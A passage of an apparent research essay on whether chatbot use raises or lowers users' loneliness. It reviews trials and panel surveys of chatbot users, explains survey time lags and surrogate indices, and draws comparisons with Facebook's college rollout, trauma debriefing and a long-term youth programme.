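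Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, and somewhat faster among students with the app (p = 0.04). Positive mood was higher in the app group by d = 0.23 at week 4 (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.43) and by 0.33 at week 6 (roughly 0.12 to 0.54). Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that students may have responded to having any supportive activity, or reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, owns shares in it.

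A waiting list can also make a treatment look better, because people in the comparison group may become more distressed when they know they are waiting for help. Tappin reports this criticism of a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness.

The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that people enjoyed the conversations. Yet by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often.

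The trial is strong evidence that asking people to use AI to think about their problems every day for a month is bad for them on average, but it's less clear how much of the harm comes from the AI. The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), lists rumination as one possible mechanism. Doing the same thing in a journal might also lower people's spirits, and the trial had no journal group. The researchers also never saw the conversations, and participants picked their own tools, so reviewers can't learn from the trial which replies to discourage.

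Which of these comparisons is right depends on the decision being made. The company with the warmer chatbot should compare it with the previous version, because those are the two products it can offer. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all needs to know what it would replace, because replacing videos a son would watch alone is different from replacing time he would spend with friends.

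### Taking the chatbot away

As more people use AI, it becomes harder to recruit non-users for trials that assign people to start using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Of those in the 14-day group who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

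Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact, and the gap in time spent socialising widened each day. Their working hours and emotional state did not change detectably. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30.

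Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that during the break they had asked family for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If the loss of such contact explains the result, it is a serious problem for conduct review, because a reviewer would find nothing wrong with a good recipe that replaced a phone call. Reviewers could detect the loss only if their standard covered missed opportunities, for instance by expecting the chatbot to suggest asking a colleague.

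There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71, which may be why 86% of the first group finished and only 74% of the second. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but those adjustments can't correct for participants' expectations. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. The researchers also admitted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

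Even a perfect experiment on stopping AI use would not directly measure the effect of starting. The two effects would be equal and opposite only if people quickly returned to the lives they would have had without AI. Someone who lost touch with a friend last year may not recover the friendship in a fortnight, so a short break could understate the harm. But a break can also benefit people in ways that never having used AI would not, because it is new and temporary and prompts them to notice how they spend their time.

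The follow-up makes it less likely that the simplest explanation is right, namely that using AI raises loneliness within days and stopping lowers it just as fast. If it were, the benefit should have shrunk once people went back to ChatGPT. It didn't, perhaps because they used it less than before. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the other group two weeks later, although the ChatGPT records that 326 of them shared showed no significant difference. The break may also have revived habits, such as asking a colleague, that continued after it ended.

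People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more than lighter users. This hints at an effect that builds up over months or years, and it doesn't fit the idea that heavy daily use explains the loneliness in Fang and colleagues' data. However, account age was not randomised, and early adopters differ from later ones in many ways.

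Loneliness rose when people started using a chatbot in the French trial and fell when people stopped in the deactivation experiment. These results are consistent, but the uses differed. The French participants talked about their feelings, while most of the Americans gave up help with everyday tasks.

### What a null result at four weeks means

Kirk and colleagues' friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on people's health, and neither did Replika. There may be no effect, the effect may be too small for the trials to detect, or it may not have appeared yet. To help readers judge the second possibility, the table gives the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting.

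| Trial | Comparison | Length | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | 0.41 |
| UBC | Chatbot or journal | 14 days | 0.40 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 14 days | 0.13 |
| Kirk and colleagues, social health | Friendly or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
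| Kirk and colleagues, emotional health | Friendly or cold chatbot | 4 weeks | 0.07 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Personal AI conversations or usual life | 28 days | 0.06 |

The first three figures are calculated from the size of the groups, which are assumed to be equal. Adjusting for people's initial scores could lower the first two to about 0.3. The figures for Zhao and Kirk are calculated from their reported p-value and intervals, and the last comes from the French team's plan.

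The null results for Replika and Sam are therefore weak evidence of no effect. Either chatbot could have raised or lowered loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the effect in the deactivation experiment, and the researchers would probably have missed it. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 is smaller than their study could reliably detect. It could still be correct, but estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too high.

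Kirk and colleagues' null result is much more informative. By the end of week four, the friendly versions had probably not worsened average emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations or social health by more than 0.02. These limits are tight for a study of people, but harm within them could still matter for a product with many users. If 10% of users have emotional health poor enough to need help, and scores follow a bell curve, a decline of 0.05 standard deviations would raise that share to 10.9%, or 9,000 more people in every million. The averages also can't rule out serious harm to a few people.

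The interval measured at week four rules out all but small harm at one month, but it cannot exclude serious harm at six months. If harm built up at a steady rate, a loss of 0.05 by week four would become 0.33 by week 26, which would be a substantial effect. Harm may not build up steadily, however. The friendly versions lost much of their appeal within the month, and people might have lost interest in them.

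Some effects took weeks to emerge. Flourish significantly improved students' positive mood by week 4 but not by week 2. In the deactivation experiment, people felt more competent and independent two weeks after the break, but not when it ended. In Kirk and colleagues' data, discussing personal matters was associated with worse emotional health after a month of conversations, but not after a single conversation. None of these results is conclusive alone, because a difference can become significant by chance.

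Four weeks is sometimes long enough for effects to appear. French participants were lonelier by then, and flattery had lowered social satisfaction by week three. The most likely explanation of the Kirk result is that friendliness itself has little or no average effect on health in the first month, at five to ten minutes a day. Both groups talked to a chatbot for the same length of time, so the trial did not test one of the more likely ways a friendlier chatbot could do harm, which is by making people talk to it for longer and see less of their friends.

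A company could test that route by letting people use the two versions as much as they liked for six months. Surveying Kirk and colleagues' participants again would be cheaper, but their conversations ended after four weeks, so it would show only whether a month with a friendly chatbot has delayed effects, not what another five months of use would do.

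## How long psychological effects take to appear

Most randomised trials of chatbots have lasted a month or less. Evidence about longer periods comes mainly from surveys of people who chose how much to use a chatbot, which makes the results hard to interpret. Researchers know more about some older exposures, such as counselling after an accident and the arrival of Facebook at American colleges, because they followed the people affected for years or even decades.

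### A year with a chatbot

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the surveys were four months apart, and that 2,149 people answered at least one and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people said they had used a chatbot socially, for example for regular conversations, companionship or advice on life decisions.

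People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. People who felt isolated also tended to use chatbots more four months later, so the influence may run both ways. But the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness depends on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection.

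Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. But the measure can change in four months. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected at the next survey. Chatbot use may well have a similar effect too small for this study to detect. Folk and Dunn urge caution about all these results because their analyses were exploratory.

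The four-month lag is also imprecise because each survey asked about the previous four months. Heavy use reported in one survey and isolation reported in the next could be anywhere from a few days to nearly eight months apart.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters and other personas. They surveyed 439 of these users again after an average of 362.5 days. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

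How intensively people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for initial well-being and later use. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of initial use (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06). The researchers did find a small indirect link through later use. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more at the start used them 0.42 standard deviations more at the end, and each standard deviation of use at the end went with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.03. The links through companionship and through sharing personal information were each about −0.02, and the companionship link was significant on only one of two measures.

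Zhang's team thinks chatbots displace time with other people. In the second survey, intensive users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about this time only in that survey, so nobody can tell whether intensive users began seeing less of other people during the year or always had.

The indirect links also depend on people's answers about chatbot use and well-being from the same survey. Chatbot use might have lowered well-being over twelve months or over the previous week, or people who had a bad month might have seen their friends less and talked to a chatbot more. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by estimating each person's use between the surveys from a mixture of their first and last answers. The association stayed negative but weakened as the estimate relied more on the first answer.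 Either a fast-acting effect or low well-being driving people to chatbots would produce this pattern.

The same group had previously surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intensive use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. Because the group surveyed these users only once, it couldn't show whether the intensive use or the low well-being came first. The year-long study gives better evidence about the order, but the improvement is smaller than the study's length suggests.

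### What a two-wave survey can show

The usual tool for such data is a cross-lagged panel model. Suppose researchers ask people about their loneliness and chatbot use in January and again in May. The model consists of two equations:

Loneliness in May = d × loneliness in January + c × chatbot use in January + everything else

Chatbot use in May = i × chatbot use in January + r × loneliness in January + everything else

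The numbers d and i measure stability, or how much of a difference between people carries over from one survey to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients, c and r, measure how well each variable predicts the other. If c is 0.05 and two people are equally lonely in January, but one uses chatbots a standard deviation more, the model predicts that the heavier user will be 0.05 standard deviations lonelier in May. A positive r means that lonely people later use chatbots more.

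Including January's loneliness is meant to deal with reverse causation. Lonely people may turn to chatbots and still be lonely in May, which would make chatbots look harmful in an analysis that left out January's loneliness. But the adjustment only works fully if the survey measures loneliness without error. Suppose that 70% of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences in loneliness, that chatbot use correlates at 0.3 with real loneliness, and that real loneliness has a stability of 0.8. Then c will be about 0.06 even if chatbots have no effect, because January's answers only partly capture how lonely people were. If 90% of the variation is real, the false effect shrinks to about 0.02.

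These figures are invented, but a false effect of 0.06 would be as large as many of the real effects researchers are looking for. A single question usually gives noisier answers than a long scale, which is another possible reason Folk and Dunn found the effect on their single question but not on the broader measure.

The model also can't remove confounding by events between the surveys, such as a breakup in February, because the January answers contain no information about them. Leszczensky and Wolbring (2022), in *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data?*, warn that reverse causation can invalidate conclusions from conventional panel models. Methodologists have proposed alternatives, but critics object that these depend on choosing the right lag.

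Drop-out can hide an effect, as it does when the loneliest heavy users stop answering, but it can also make one appear where there is none. For example, 10 of 100 heavy users and 10 of 100 light users might become lonelier. If half of the other 90 heavy users lose interest in chatbots and skip the second survey, it will find 10 lonelier people among 55 heavy users, or 18%, compared with 10% of light users.

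In the Character.AI study, about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website Zhang's team used to recruit them. Few of the others refused to take part again, since 439 of the roughly 478 people the team could still contact answered. But people who initially used chatbots more were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of initial chatbot use and 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being.

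The raw averages are misleading because happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.99 in the first survey, which includes everyone, and 4.41 in the second, which includes only those who returned. The researchers adjusted their models for each person's chance of returning, though they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from factors they didn't measure.

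Despite these problems, both year-long studies are better than most research on this subject. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) examined 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it. Yan rated 16 as weaker evidence about the direction of effects, six as moderate, and none as strong evidence of causation.

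### Choosing when to ask again

A survey's result also depends on how long the researchers wait. Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, worked out how. They assume that one variable affects the other continuously and that there is no effect in the opposite direction. If c is the effect over one month, and d and i are monthly stabilities, the coefficient that researchers should find after t months is:

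c × (dᵗ − iᵗ) / (d − i)

The coefficient grows at first because each month's use adds to loneliness. Then it shrinks, because people's loneliness and chatbot use both drift back towards their usual levels. It peaks at:

t = −ln(ln d / ln i) / (ln d − ln i)

In one of Dormann and Griffin's examples, the predictor has a monthly stability of 0.83 and the outcome 0.82, so the measured effect peaks when surveys are 5.2 months apart. The formula for this interval doesn't include the size of the effect. It depends only on how long people stay above or below their usual levels. The effect in this model begins at once, so a best interval of five months doesn't mean the effect takes five months to begin.

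Survey coefficients mostly describe people who happened to use a chatbot a lot in January, because heavy users tend to cut back. But a company that introduces a clingier chatbot cares about people who keep using it a lot. The table uses the same stabilities and an invented effect of 0.05 standard deviations per month.

| Months after the start | Survey coefficient for initial use | Effect if the extra use continues |
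| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

After two years, a survey would show almost no effect, although people who had kept up the extra use would be substantially lonelier. A trial that kept its two groups on different chatbots would measure the effect in the last column. By the earlier sample-size formula, the trial would need about 6,300 people per group to detect the effect after one month, but only about 250 after a year. A longer trial can therefore be much smaller if the effect builds up in this way and people don't drop out.

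The best interval for real surveys of chatbot users is hard to calculate because nobody knows the true stabilities. In the Character.AI study, the yearly stability was 0.42 for intensity of use and 0.75 for well-being. With these figures, Dormann and Griffin's formula gives a best interval of nearly two years. But some of that 0.75 probably comes from lasting differences in temperament. If so, a temporary fall in well-being would fade faster than 0.75 implies, and the best interval would be shorter. Dormann and Griffin think published stabilities are usually too high for reasons like this.

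A later article, *Start even Smaller, and then more Random* (Dormann, 2022), argues for even shorter gaps between surveys. Estimates are more precise when surveys are closer together, so an effect is easiest to detect at a shorter interval than the one that gives the largest coefficient. Dormann also found that studies of job stress favoured intervals such as six months or one, two, three, five, seven or ten years, and suspects that researchers choose them because they are "nice numbers". He recommends varying the interval at random. The intervals in Zhang's team's study did vary, with a standard deviation of 88 days, but because of the timing of recruitment rather than a random draw.

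Choosing the wrong interval can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. According to Statistical Horizons' *Getting the Lags Right*, this can happen in a fixed effects model, which compares each person's answers with that person's own average. If chatbot use affects loneliness only within the same survey wave, but researchers model loneliness as depending on use in the previous wave, the estimate will on average be minus half the true effect. A chatbot that made people lonelier within days could then appear to make them less lonely months later.

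In studies of other internet use, the findings can depend on the time between surveys. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) reports on 753 Finnish adults who answered six surveys. When their internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual. But problematic use did not predict loneliness six or twelve months later, nor did loneliness predict problematic use. Any effects may have faded between surveys, or other events may have raised both at once.

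*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) analysed 1,200 Chinese students who answered three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But students who felt more supported were also more anxious about social interaction eight weeks later, and anxious students were lonelier eight weeks after that. If these links are causal, someone who checked after eight weeks would see the reduction in loneliness but miss the added loneliness from anxiety, which took sixteen weeks to appear. Hu measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used chatbots.

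*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* surveyed 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 to 98 about every three years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness (β = −0.07), and loneliness didn't predict later use. Surveys three years apart can therefore still detect an effect, but a chatbot may affect people differently from technology that connects them with each other.

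### Facebook arrives at US colleges

Facebook's rollout provides better evidence about timing because individual students didn't control when it reached their college. The site launched at Harvard in February 2004, spread college by college, and opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health.

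The study used difference-in-differences. If an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 at a college that has just got Facebook and by 0.02 over the same period at one that doesn't have it yet, the estimated effect is 0.08. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook the index would have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this equals a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm was greatest among students whose age, gender and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. They think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with those of their peers.

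Facebook's negative effect on students' mental health appeared to grow with exposure. In The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says*, Makarin gives the example of Harvard in late 2004, when a first-year student had had Facebook for one semester and a second-year student for two, and the effect seemed stronger in the second-year student. The study compared students at the same college with different lengths of exposure, up to two and a half years, and over that time the effect increased if anything. The researchers caution that the effect could be quite different later, for instance if people learn to avoid the harm.

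A semester is about the shortest time this study could have detected an effect in. The researchers had to group colleges by the semester in which Facebook arrived, to protect the colleges' privacy, so they couldn't tell whether students felt worse after two weeks or three months. The survey asked students about their health, not their opinion of Facebook. Students joined in large numbers, which would have looked like success to the company, but more of them also reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

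Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, questions this result because it depends on comparing students at elite universities, which got Facebook first, with students at colleges that got it last, including community colleges. The elite students already had worse mental health before Facebook, by about as much as the estimated effect. This makes it harder to believe that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Facebook. The estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, when the first group of colleges is excluded, and it is no longer statistically significant when either the first or the last group is excluded.

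Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group removes the students who had used Facebook longest and may have been most vulnerable, so they would expect a smaller estimate. This is a fair point, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about parallel trends. The evidence that the effect grew is a little more secure than Eckles's criticism might suggest, because it also comes from comparisons within colleges. Eckles didn't assess those comparisons, and notes that they have their own weaknesses.

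Facebook reached whole colleges at once, so the estimate includes effects on students whose friends used it. A trial that gives a chatbot to scattered individuals would miss some of these effects. If a user stops calling a friend, the friend may become lonelier too, but usually isn't in the trial.

### Debriefing after trauma

Single-session debriefing is more like a supportive chatbot. Soon after a traumatic event, a counsellor asks someone to describe what happened and how it felt, then explains common reactions and ways of coping. By the 1990s many hospitals and employers offered it, hoping to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

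In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (1997), Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues randomly assigned 133 people with burns to debriefing or no debriefing, and interviewed most of them after 3 and 13 months. At 13 months, 26% of the debriefed group had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. But the debriefed group started with more severe burns and more distress, which could explain some of the gap.

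Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed people for longer in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*. About four months after the accident, debriefing had brought no benefit. After three years, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more anxiety as car passengers than those who had not been debriefed. The difference was clearest among patients who had been most troubled by memories of the accident at the start. Those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while the others had recovered. The trial began with only 106 patients, and many had dropped out by the three-year follow-up.

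In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found from the randomised trials that single-session debriefing didn't prevent PTSD. The evidence that it does harm is less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't help.

People who had been through debriefing often said they had found it useful. Carlier, Voerman and Gersons (2000) found that debriefed Dutch police officers were highly satisfied with it but no better off six months later than officers who hadn't had it. One week after the traumatic event, the debriefed officers had more symptoms of PTSD. The study wasn't randomised, but the result suggests that anyone who measured symptoms instead of satisfaction could have seen some harm within days.

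Conduct review wouldn't have caught the problem, because the debriefing manual itself was based on the mistaken belief that talking through a trauma straight away helps people recover. A rule that a chatbot should encourage distressed users to describe their feelings in detail could also be based on a mistaken belief.

### Thirty years after a youth programme

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is the best-known example of harm that researchers found late. It began in Massachusetts in 1939 and aimed to prevent delinquency. The organisers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For an average of about five years, counsellors regularly visited the boys chosen for help and their families, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp.

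*An Experiment in the Prevention of Delinquency* (Powers and Witmer, 1951) found little sign that the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study had reduced delinquency. A follow-up in the 1950s found no benefit either. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) traced the participants in middle age. About as many treated as untreated men had committed crimes, but the treated men were more likely to have committed more than one. They also had more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, more stress-related disease and less satisfying work.

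About two thirds of the treated men who answered McCord's questionnaire said the programme had helped them. Some thought it had kept them off the streets. They could not know how their lives would have gone without it, but McCord could compare each of them with the untreated boy he had been paired with.

Nobody knows when the harm began. It could have started at a summer camp in the 1940s and been too small to show in the early court records, or developed in adulthood. Some outcomes, such as heart disease and dissatisfaction with work, could hardly have appeared while the participants were boys. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences may have arisen by chance. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) checked death records 72 years after the programme and found no difference in mortality.

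Decades later, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) used the counsellors' records to show that the harm was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, perhaps because boys encouraged each other to misbehave there. Someone reading the records in 1945 would have had little reason to object to summer camp, but researchers who also knew the outcomes could identify a likely cause. AI companies could make similar discoveries if, with users' consent, they kept records of their chatbots' behaviour for as long as anyone might want to follow up those users.

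### Whether "months" is the right lag

For each study, the table shows when researchers could first have detected an effect and when they found one. The first check is the earliest follow-up, or the shortest gap between surveys, that could have revealed the effect.

| Exposure | Outcome | First check | When researchers found an effect | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social use of chatbots (Folk and Dunn) | More emotional isolation | 4 months | 4 months | Four surveys |
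| Character.AI (Zhang and colleagues) | Lower well-being | About 12 months | About 12 months, linked to use at that time | Two surveys |
| Feeling supported by chatbots (Hu) | Less loneliness, more social anxiety | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Three surveys |
| Facebook (Braghieri and colleagues) | Worse mental health | About one semester | Within the first semesters, growing for up to 2.5 years | Staggered arrival |
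| Debriefing after burns | More PTSD | 3 months | 13 months | Randomised trial |
| Debriefing after road accidents | More symptoms, worse functioning | About 4 months | 3 years | Randomised trial |
| Cambridge-Somerville programme | Repeated crime, illness | End of programme | About 30 years after it ended | Randomised trial |

In every row for the chatbot surveys, the last two timings are the same because researchers found an effect the first time they could have. The lags therefore reflect when they scheduled their surveys more than how quickly chatbots affect people. In the French trial, people were lonelier after 28 days of personal conversations with AI, which suggests that some effects need only weeks. "Months" is a reasonable guess at how long an effect on loneliness takes to become measurable, but nobody has shown that the effect takes months to begin.

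The time an effect takes to reach full size is even less certain. If loneliness has a monthly stability of 0.82, steady extra use of a chatbot produces half of its eventual effect in about three and a half months. If loneliness is as stable as well-being appeared to be in the Character.AI study, that takes about two years and five months. Facebook's apparent effect was still growing after two years, which fits the longer estimate better, although students may also have used Facebook more during that time.

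The debriefing trials and the Cambridge-Somerville study show that a reassuring first follow-up can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Both became famous because their results surprised people, and programmes found harmless after thirty years attract much less attention. The reported lag in both also depends on when researchers followed up. If McCord had traced the men in 1960, she might have reported a harm that took fifteen years to appear.

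The lag is unknown for several of the effects that worry people most. The chatbot surveys followed adults and college students, so they provide no evidence about someone who starts confiding in a chatbot at twelve. None of them measured how long it takes to lose a friendship, or whether people recover after they stop using chatbots. A rare harm such as a psychiatric crisis may come within days for one person and never for most others, so it may have no typical lag.

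A company could learn more by surveying its users at irregular intervals, perhaps after two weeks, five weeks, four months and eleven months, and continuing after they stop using the product. It would also need a comparison group, such as users who keep the old version of the chatbot. Zhang's team had no comparison group and no record of how Character.AI changed its models during the study, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026.

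## Long platform experiments and short-term proxies

Online platforms had to deal with delayed results long before chatbot developers did. A product team may want to know whether a change will keep people using an app six months from now, but it usually has to decide within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies handle this, drawing on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

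Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. Some also keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who go without a change for months or years so that the company can measure the change's long-run effect. Holdouts are too slow and costly for most decisions, so companies usually predict the long-run effect from something they can measure early.

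A chatbot company could do the same, as a middle option between conduct review and waiting for outcomes. Four weeks after making its chatbot warmer, it could ask users how often they see their friends and use the answers to forecast their loneliness at six months. The answers describe users' lives rather than the chatbot's replies, and they arrive five months sooner than the loneliness scores. But the forecast's accuracy depends on how strongly the early answers are related to later loneliness.

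### Combining early measures into an index

A surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction of a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build it from two sets of data. In a new experiment, researchers know who got the change and have everyone's early measures, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. In older data, they have early measures and late outcomes for people outside the experiment. From the older data they estimate:

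index(s, x) = average late outcome of people with early measures s and initial characteristics x

They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment:

estimated long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it

If the late outcome changes linearly with each early measure, researchers can multiply each early effect by that measure's weight in the older data and add the results. Here is an invented example for the warmer chatbot, with loneliness at six months measured in standard deviations.

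| Measure at week 4 | Loneliness per extra unit, from older data | Early effect of the warmer chatbot | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenings with friends per week | −0.10 | −0.2 | +0.02 |
| Hours with the chatbot per day | +0.04 | +0.5 | +0.02 |
| **Forecast effect on loneliness** | | | **+0.04** |

The forecast is correct if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfounded treatment.** Nothing that affects the outcomes also determines who gets the change, once researchers account for initial characteristics. Random assignment takes care of this.
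- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same early measures and initial characteristics, those who got the change do no better or worse later than those who didn't. In practice, the change must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, and no hidden factor may influence both.
- **Comparability.** Early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the older data and in the new experiment.

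Suppose the warmer chatbot also makes friends seem dull by comparison, which adds 0.03 to loneliness without changing how many evenings people spend with them. The true effect is then 0.07, and the index misses almost half of it. Or suppose that many people in the older data saw little of their friends because they had just moved to a new city. Part of the −0.10 is then due to the move, so the index overstates how much an evening with friends helps.

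Athey and colleagues prove that such errors can't be detected from the two sets of data, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. Adding early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, since they cover more of the ways a change could affect people. Hung and Chen (2026) show in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* how extra measures can also correct for a hidden factor, such as ability in a study of job training. Their method still assumes that the change affects the late outcome only through the early measures.

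The index did well in a test on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had followed participants in a randomised trial for nine years, so Athey and colleagues could set aside the later results from one county, Riverside, and forecast them with data from three other places. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

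| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect over the first six quarters was almost twice its nine-year average, because the benefit later faded. The index's forecast of that average was nearly right, but it depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would be consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The task was also easier than forecasting loneliness at month six, since the nine-year average included the six quarters used for the forecast.

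### The surrogate paradox

A measure can predict an outcome well even if changing the measure doesn't improve the outcome. A well-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives.

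The CAST researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to take either that drug or a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

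This is a surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the proxy and worsens the outcome. The drugs suppressed extra beats, but they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. The proxy failed because the count of extra beats didn't capture this other effect on survival. More data on untreated patients would have made doctors more confident in the proxy without revealing the danger.

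The paradox can also arise when a change affects different people in different ways. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example from video streaming, which I illustrate here with invented figures. Suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal and 20% are close to cancelling. A change makes loyal subscribers watch ten minutes more a day and the others five minutes less, so average viewing rises by seven minutes. But the loyal subscribers were going to stay anyway, and if cancellations in the other group rise from 20% to 22%, the company loses more subscribers than before.

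A warmer chatbot could have the same kind of effect on friendships. If it helped sociable users arrange a few more evenings out, but isolated users dropped their one weekly phone call, average contact with friends might rise while loneliness got worse.

### How often short experiments mislead

Most experts at the workshop thought that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run effects. They suspected that reversals seem more common in published work than they are because they are more interesting. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment whose statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

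The most detailed figures come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 versions of its recommendation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then checked whether Netflix would have made the same launch decisions using the full 63 days of data. The decisions matched about 95% of the time.

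The agreement is high partly because most versions weren't worth launching. The two-week index identified 65% of the versions that were worth launching based on two months of data, and 79% of the versions it identified were worth launching. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about one version in ten was worth launching, so a team that launched nothing would have made the right decision about 90% of the time.

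On the other hand, if Netflix had relied on the index, it would never have launched a version that the two-month data showed to be significantly worse. That is good evidence against frequent reversals, at least over two months. The index was more likely to miss an effect than to get its direction wrong. About 21% of versions had a significant effect after two months, but only 13.5% did according to the index.

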